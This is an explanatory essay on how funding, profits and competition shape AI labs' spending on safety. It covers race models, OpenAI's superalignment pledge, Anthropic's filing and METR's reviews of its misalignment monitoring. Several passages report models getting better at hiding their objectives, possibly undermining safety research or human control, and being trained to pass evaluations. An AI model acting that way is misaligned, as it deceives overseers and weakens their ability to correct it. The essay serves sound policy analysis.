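Politicians would decide how to spend a wealth fund's money, and they might prefer something more popular than mathematics. Alaska's governor cut the dividend from the state's fund roughly in half in 2016 because the state was short of money. A wealth fund would also give the government the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation, because rules that made AI products less addictive could reduce the value of the fund's shares.

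### Royalties for public computing

Tomašev, Franklin and other Google DeepMind researchers observe in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that governments often pay for early research while companies collect the profit. AI could make this worse, because labs train their models on public databases and published papers. If companies still own whatever they discover, public computing programs might merely lower their costs.

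Their solution is to give the public computing program a share of the royalties:

1. AI agents and human scientists record each contribution to a discovery, including the data and computing they used.
2. If the project used public data or computing, its contract reserves part of any licensing income for the public program.
3. When a company pays to use the discovery, a smart contract, which is a program that makes payments automatically, divides the money.
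4. The program spends its share on computing for the next group of researchers.

The contract could also require an affordable price for products such as vaccines. Tomašev and colleagues admit that nobody may be able to calculate exactly what each contribution was worth, so the shares would have to follow a simpler rule.

The royalties would probably be small. Suppose a drug has $1 billion in yearly sales, its maker pays a 5% royalty, and the public program receives a tenth of the royalty. The program would earn $5 million a year. To cover the $430 million a year proposed for the American program, it would need royalties from 86 such drugs at once.

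A public computing program would earn no royalties from a theorem, or from an AI-designed drug whose patent failed in court. If the program depended on royalties, its managers would have a reason to favor projects that could earn them, and public computing would become less useful for the discoveries that companies neglect. Royalties are safer as an addition to a budget that the government pays in any case.

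### How far the money would go

The table compares these sums with Anthropic's expenses in the third quarter of 2026.

| Source of money | Amount | How long it would cover Anthropic's expenses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's health data grants | $125 million | 16 hours |
| Grants the foundation approved in eight months | $1 billion | 5 days |
| DeepMind debt that Google canceled in 2019 | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
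| Proposed US public computing program, six years | $2.6 billion | 2 weeks |
| Yearly income from a 10% public stake in Anthropic | $6 billion | 1 month |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment | $25 billion | 4 months |
| Alphabet's profit in 2025 | about $130 billion | 1.9 years |
| OpenAI Foundation's entire holdings | $167 billion | 2.4 years |
| US federal research and development, one year | $200 billion | 2.9 years |

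Only a very profitable company or a large government could pay for a frontier lab year after year. The foundation's holdings would last a couple of years at most, and selling them all would push down their price.

A funder doesn't have to cover all of a lab's costs, though. To change what the lab sells, the funder has to replace the income from a particular product rather than just cover a loss. A gift of $567 million would have eliminated Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter, but customers would still have supplied 97% of the money, so Anthropic would have had the same reasons to please them.

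That is still possible for ChatGPT's ads. At the Cyber Monday pace, they bring in $3 billion a year, which is 1.8% of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings. American charity law would make it hard for the foundation to give that money to a company whose other owners would also benefit. But it could appoint directors willing to give up the ads, and accept that its own shares would be worth less. If OpenAI reaches its target of $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030, that choice will cost the foundation far more.

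## What happens to spending on safety?

A funder could free a lab from selling ads and still give it no reason to make its models less dangerous. Customers pay for only some of the work that makes models safer.

### Which safety work do customers pay for?

Customers pay for reliability and security because they lose money without them. Suppose mistakes by AI agents cost an insurance company $10 million a year. A lab that halves the mistakes can charge that company up to $5 million more a year, and a rival that doesn't may lose the contract.

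Research on controlling AI is harder to sell because its results help everyone. Suppose a $50 million project would produce a reliable test of whether a model is hiding its goals. The test would save each of five labs $20 million in accidents and be worth $10 billion to everyone else. A lab that paid for the project alone would capture about 0.2% of the value and lose $30 million, so each lab would rather wait for another to pay. A lab could also keep the test secret and advertise a safer model, but the other four labs' models would stay as dangerous as before.

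Some safety research pays for itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, described a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behavior, so that it could pursue goals that people find hard to specify. OpenAI later used the method to turn models that only continued text into assistants such as ChatGPT. Markets will probably fund safety research that also improves the product and neglect dangers that customers have not yet encountered.

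A lab that holds back a model for three months has more time to find faults, and banks and governments have more time to prepare. Other people get most of that benefit, while the lab bears most of the cost in lost sales. If rivals release similar models in the meantime, the lab also loses customers, and the world gains very little time.

### A model of labs that cut corners to finish first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each lab has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a lab down, so the lab with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

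A lab's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". It ranges from 0, where the lab doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where the lab thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose lab A is ahead of lab B by 0.3, both labs know it, and e is 0.5.

1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B can win with a level just under 0.5, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.5. If B lets A win, it expects 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so B cuts its safety and wins.
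2. If A chooses 0.6, B can win only with a level below 0.3, which gives it a payoff of less than 0.3. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so B has no reason to cut its safety.
3. A therefore chooses 0.6, the safest level at which B won't overtake it. The chance of disaster is 40%.

In general, a leader with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

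| A's lead | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | none | 40% | 70% |

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, each of n labs chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), again up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two labs choose full safety, four labs choose 0.5 and ten choose 0.2. Adding competitors therefore raises the risk for everyone in this model, even though it may lower prices for customers.

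Labs also become less safe when they know one another's progress. If the two labs that chose full safety could see each other's capability, the average chance of disaster would rise from zero to 42%. A small cut in safety changes the winner only when the labs are almost level, so a lab that doesn't know its position has little reason to make one. But when two labs know they are level, either can win with a tiny cut.

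Real labs know roughly how they compare with their rivals, because they sell their models and publish test scores. But they compete again every few months, and a safer model can win customers. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race, in which safety only slows a lab down and the labs can't make agreements. These assumptions fit a race to build self-improving AI better than they fit the sale of coding tools.

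### Do high profits make a lab safer?

High profits could let a lab spend more on safety or give it more reason to rush, depending on whether it would still earn those profits if it came second.

Suppose each month of delay lowers a lab's chance of being first with a new model by five percentage points. It also lowers the chance of an accident by two points, and an accident would cost the lab $50 billion, so the extra safety is worth $1 billion to the lab. If being first earns the lab $10 billion more than being second, a month's delay costs it $500 million and it waits. If being first earns it $100 billion more, the delay costs $5 billion and it goes ahead.

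If an accident would also cost the rest of the world $1 trillion, the month is worth another $20 billion to other people. They would want the lab to wait in either case, unless the delay cost them more than that. A lab with only three weeks of cash can't wait a month.

Evidence from airlines supports the idea that profits improve safety. The economist Nancy Rose found in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly if they were small. But a crash hurts the airline that causes it, and regulators set minimum standards for all airlines. An AI lab may bear a much smaller share of the harm it causes.

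OpenAI's experience fits the other prediction better. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that some had less than a week for a newer model. OpenAI's revenue grew several times over between those releases, but it was still losing money, so it may have been under pressure from both the prize and a lack of cash.

Profitable companies do not consistently do more for safety. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. Of these, only Google's parent company and Meta made large profits. The grades cover policies and published practices, not spending, so they are only rough evidence.

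### What would customers, advertisers and governments pay for?

Business customers, whom CNAS expects to be more cautious than consumers, care about some of the same risks as the public. A bank that gives an agent access to its accounts has a strong reason to ask how often the agent exceeds its instructions, but much less reason to pay for research on whether a model that doesn't exist yet will deceive its developers. A lab can also lose business if it delays, because business customers often use several labs' models and move work to whichever is best.

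Advertisers would pay for safety that protects their brands, such as filters that keep a bank's ad away from a conversation about suicide. They have no particular stake in how a lab controls its unreleased models, and ad revenue rises with engagement, which can encourage labs to make their models sycophantic. But ad revenue depends more on audience size than on having the best model. If a lab with a large, loyal audience delayed a release by three months, it might therefore lose less in ad revenue than in sales to businesses.

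A public funder could pay for research on condition that the lab publishes it, and could compensate a lab for waiting. But governments compete too, and CNAS warns that the United States could neglect safety to stay ahead of other countries. It also warns that an American pause could let less careful rivals catch up.

The US government has also punished a lab for keeping its safeguards. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The Defense Department then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

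### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose. In its filing, Anthropic defines that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty allows directors to accept a lower profit for the sake of safety, but it doesn't specify how much lower.

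According to the filing, outside shareholders have little power to demand faster growth. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety.

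About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan. It also admits that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) could undermine that work. The models have become better at hiding their objectives, and the company says its ability to measure their alignment may decline. If so, maintaining the same level of safety may cost more each year.

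Anthropic says it may delay, restrict or withhold a model after testing it. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that, under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the assessment. Sharma suggests that boards ask before each launch what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customers and executives' pay.

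Anthropic could afford such a delay. If it lost half a quarter's revenue and its expenses stayed the same, it would need about $8.5 billion, or 6% of the cash, short-term investments and credit it had at the end of September. The greater harm would be to its competitive position, because customers and researchers might move to labs that hadn't waited. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, so losing half of it would have added $5 billion to its adjusted loss of $10.9 billion.

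Anthropic has nevertheless become less willing to promise to pause training on its own. In 2023 it said it would pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that commitment on February 24, 2026, the same month investors valued it at $380 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The replacement includes nonbinding goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on.

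According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic said in a June report that it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz reads the October filing the same way. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, perhaps because it wants to look like a normal company to investors.

The dates fit the prediction that a larger prize makes a lab less willing to wait. They also fit Anthropic's own explanation, since its rivals were becoming stronger and had not promised to pause either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and that labs must now improve their models more slowly. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure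 was one reason developers kept going, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Labs do accept some delay on their own. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety. Neither company has said what this cost.

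### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. This is the clearest numerical pledge a frontier lab has made on safety.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never allocated it close to 20%.

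Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share of the company's computing capacity would soon have been much smaller. OpenAI's Sarah Friar put that capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the pledge covered a fifth of the 2023 figure, the team would have received 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. OpenAI may also have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, in which case the share would have been larger.

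Figures for staff are just as patchy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That same month, Google DeepMind's researchers reported that their equivalent team had grown by 37% so far that year. The two figures cover different kinds of work, and both are now more than two years old. Amodei says only that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks.

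Labs also give money to outside researchers. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, an international research fund that the British government set up. OpenAI spent that much about every 42 minutes in the third quarter. A grant of this size can be very useful to a university group, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about how OpenAI divides its own budget.

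### METR's reviews of Anthropic

If a lab doesn't publish its safety budget, outsiders can still examine how well its safeguards work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the August 2026 risk report in which Anthropic concluded that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring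 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. We can't tell from the review how much money better safeguards would take. Some of the weaknesses might need more staff, and others might need a scientific advance that nobody knows how to produce by spending more. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

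The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during its review of the text.

For another assessment, in November, METR saw far more private data, but this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how fast AI was speeding up its research. The company said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That reason is plausible but also commercially convenient. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they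 had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

### Can labs agree to slow down?

Labs may all gain by delaying releases together, even if each would lose by delaying alone. Suppose two labs can release new models now or in three months. If both release now, each earns $10 billion. If both wait, each earns $9 billion. If only one waits, it earns $5 billion and the other earns $14 billion. Each lab also values the reduction in risk from each lab that waits, including itself, at $1 billion.

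| | B releases now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases now | A gets $10 billion | A gets $15 billion |
| A waits | A gets $6 billion | A gets $11 billion |

Whatever B does, A does better by releasing now, and the same is true for B. So both release now and end up with $10 billion each, although they would have had $11 billion each if both had waited. A binding agreement to wait would solve their problem, but an agreement between rivals to hold back a product could violate competition law.

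On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of subscribers across the country, claiming the companies had made an illegal deal that would give customers less for their money, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

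The plaintiffs object to companies that replace "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, but not to a company that slows down by itself. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The companies could use the same statement to explain why they need an agreement.

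Safety is a weak defense under American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court replied that the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. But the subscribers still have to prove that the labs made an agreement, and public statements of support for an idea may not count as one.

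Amodei had foreseen the problem. He asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Trump rejected the calls for regulation. CNAS had proposed in May that officials set out when labs may share information and coordinate on safety. Such guidance would be quicker than a new law, but private customers could still sue.

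### CNAS's proposals

CNAS wants labs to bear more of the cost of the risks they create, which would make safety profitable without rigid rules. It recommends combining disclosure, liability, insurance and government purchasing.

Disclosure would let customers and investors reward safer labs. CNAS would also require labs to tell the government about certain severe risks, particularly from models they use only internally, because no customer can complain about those. Amodei's legislative proposals from November go further. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include independent testing and evaluators who work inside a lab with access like an employee's.

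In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, labs take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, so a public report on how close each lab is to a breakthrough could make the race more dangerous. A report on safeguards and accidents shouldn't have that effect, and it could reassure a lab that its rivals aren't neglecting safety. Labs could give regulators details of their capabilities in private.

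Liability would make a lab pay for harm to others, but a lab can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a lab has $150 billion and its new model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the lab's expected loss is only $1.5 billion, so liability gives it reason to spend at most $1.5 billion to prevent the accident. Liability therefore works much better for a faulty coding agent than for a pandemic. As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

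Insurance has a similar limit. Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Insurers could still cover ordinary failures, and they would have a reason to inspect labs and charge careless ones more.

Each American nuclear plant site carries about $500 million of private insurance. After a serious accident, every reactor's owner must also pay into a shared fund, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Reactor owners therefore have a financial interest in one another's safety. A shared fund would give AI labs the same interest, though $16 billion would cover less than 0.2% of the losses from a $10 trillion disaster.

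Government purchasing is the easiest proposal to start because an agency can write safety requirements into its next contract. CNAS also proposes attaching basic safety and security conditions to data center approvals, which could matter more to a lab than a modest contract. But Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that a government may use its buying power to remove a safeguard. Published requirements that apply to every supplier would make this harder.

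### Who should pay for evaluations?

An evaluation is a public good if the evaluator publishes it. Suppose a thorough test of a new model costs $5 million, and 1,000 banks would each value the results at $50,000. Together the banks would gain $50 million, but no bank would pay for the test by itself, and each could read the results for free if another bank did. Rival labs could also learn from the methods.

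The lab itself could pay, but it would then choose its own examiner. Credit rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could take their business elsewhere. METR has relied on donations instead of fees from labs. That removes the financial conflict but leaves METR dependent on donors and on the access each lab is willing to give.

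Governments already fund some of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year in 2025. That would cover 11 hours of Anthropic's expenses in the third quarter of 2026. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year, so a 0.1% levy on revenue would raise about $108 million. If a public body collected the money and assigned the evaluators, no lab could choose a lenient one.

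Besides money, an evaluator would need access to training records and to the internal models that CNAS worries about, and probably a legal right to publish what it finds. If it can see only a finished model, it can't tell whether the lab trained that model to do well on the tests. Public money would also bring political risks, since a government that wanted faster progress could cut the budget of an evaluator that kept finding problems.

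### What spending data would reveal

As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's yearly safety budget was public. Outsiders therefore can't say whether safety's share of spending has risen or fallen, or whether it changed when OpenAI began selling ads or when Anthropic became profitable.

A single total for safety spending could be misleading. Suppose a lab raises its safety spending from $200 million to $500 million while its whole budget grows from $5 billion to $50 billion. It spends two and a half times as much on safety, but safety's share of the budget falls from 4% to 1%. Which number matters depends on whether the cost of making a model safe grows with the cost of building it, which nobody knows. The lab could also raise both numbers by counting as safety its ordinary computer security or the training that makes its chatbot more pleasant.

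It would be more useful for labs to report spending on product reliability, security, and published research separately. Safety's share of computing power would also be useful, because researchers need chips to run large experiments. Labs could report delays by giving the date each model was ready, the date it was released, and the reason for the gap. Even with five years of such figures from five labs, it would be hard to separate the effect of profits from everything else that changed as the models improved.
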